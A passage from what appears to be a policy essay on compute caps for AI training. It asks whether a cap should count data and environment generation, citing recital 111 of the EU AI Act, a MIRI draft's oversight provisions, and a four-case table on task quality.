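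So the answer depends on an assumption about how research works, and data from only four labs can't settle whether it's right. The estimates also cover research as a whole, where labour includes inventing algorithms as well as making tasks. A cap would also stop the largest models from growing, which hadn't happened in the years Whitfill and Wu studied.

The example of the million environments gives some reason to expect a low elasticity for the number of tasks. Once a lab has as many tasks as it has the compute to train on, another task adds nothing unless it replaces a worse one. But better tasks could teach the model more with the same compute. If human work makes up for a cap, it will probably do so by raising task quality.

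### How the answer depends on the rule

A regulator can't judge the quality of training data from a FLOP count. Under recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can decide that a model below the compute threshold poses systemic risk, and it may consider the quality of the training data, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. An agent that became powerful through excellent training environments could therefore qualify. MIRI's draft would let the staff of its oversight body inspect the training data in monitored runs and see whether the tasks were improving. The staff could also adjust the thresholds, and the draft would restrict research into better algorithms.

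Other caps would rely on the count itself. Whether a cap should include data generation depends partly on how far data quality reduces to compute, which varies by type of work. Formal proofs come closest to the first row of the table below, and work that depends on a company's unwritten habits belongs in the second. In all four cases, the cap limits how much a lab can train on the environments it has.

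| | The cap counts generation | The cap leaves generation out |
|---|---|---|
| Quality reduces to compute | The cap limits making environments as well as training on them. A lab can improve its environments only by taking compute from training or by using it more efficiently. | A lab can use unlimited compute to write and screen better environments, and the cap limits only the training. |
| Quality depends on people or real-world contact | A lab can stay under the cap and improve its agents by buying better tasks. Counting generation makes those tasks more attractive. | A lab can buy better tasks and also generate as many as it likes, but the generated ones add little where human input is missing. |
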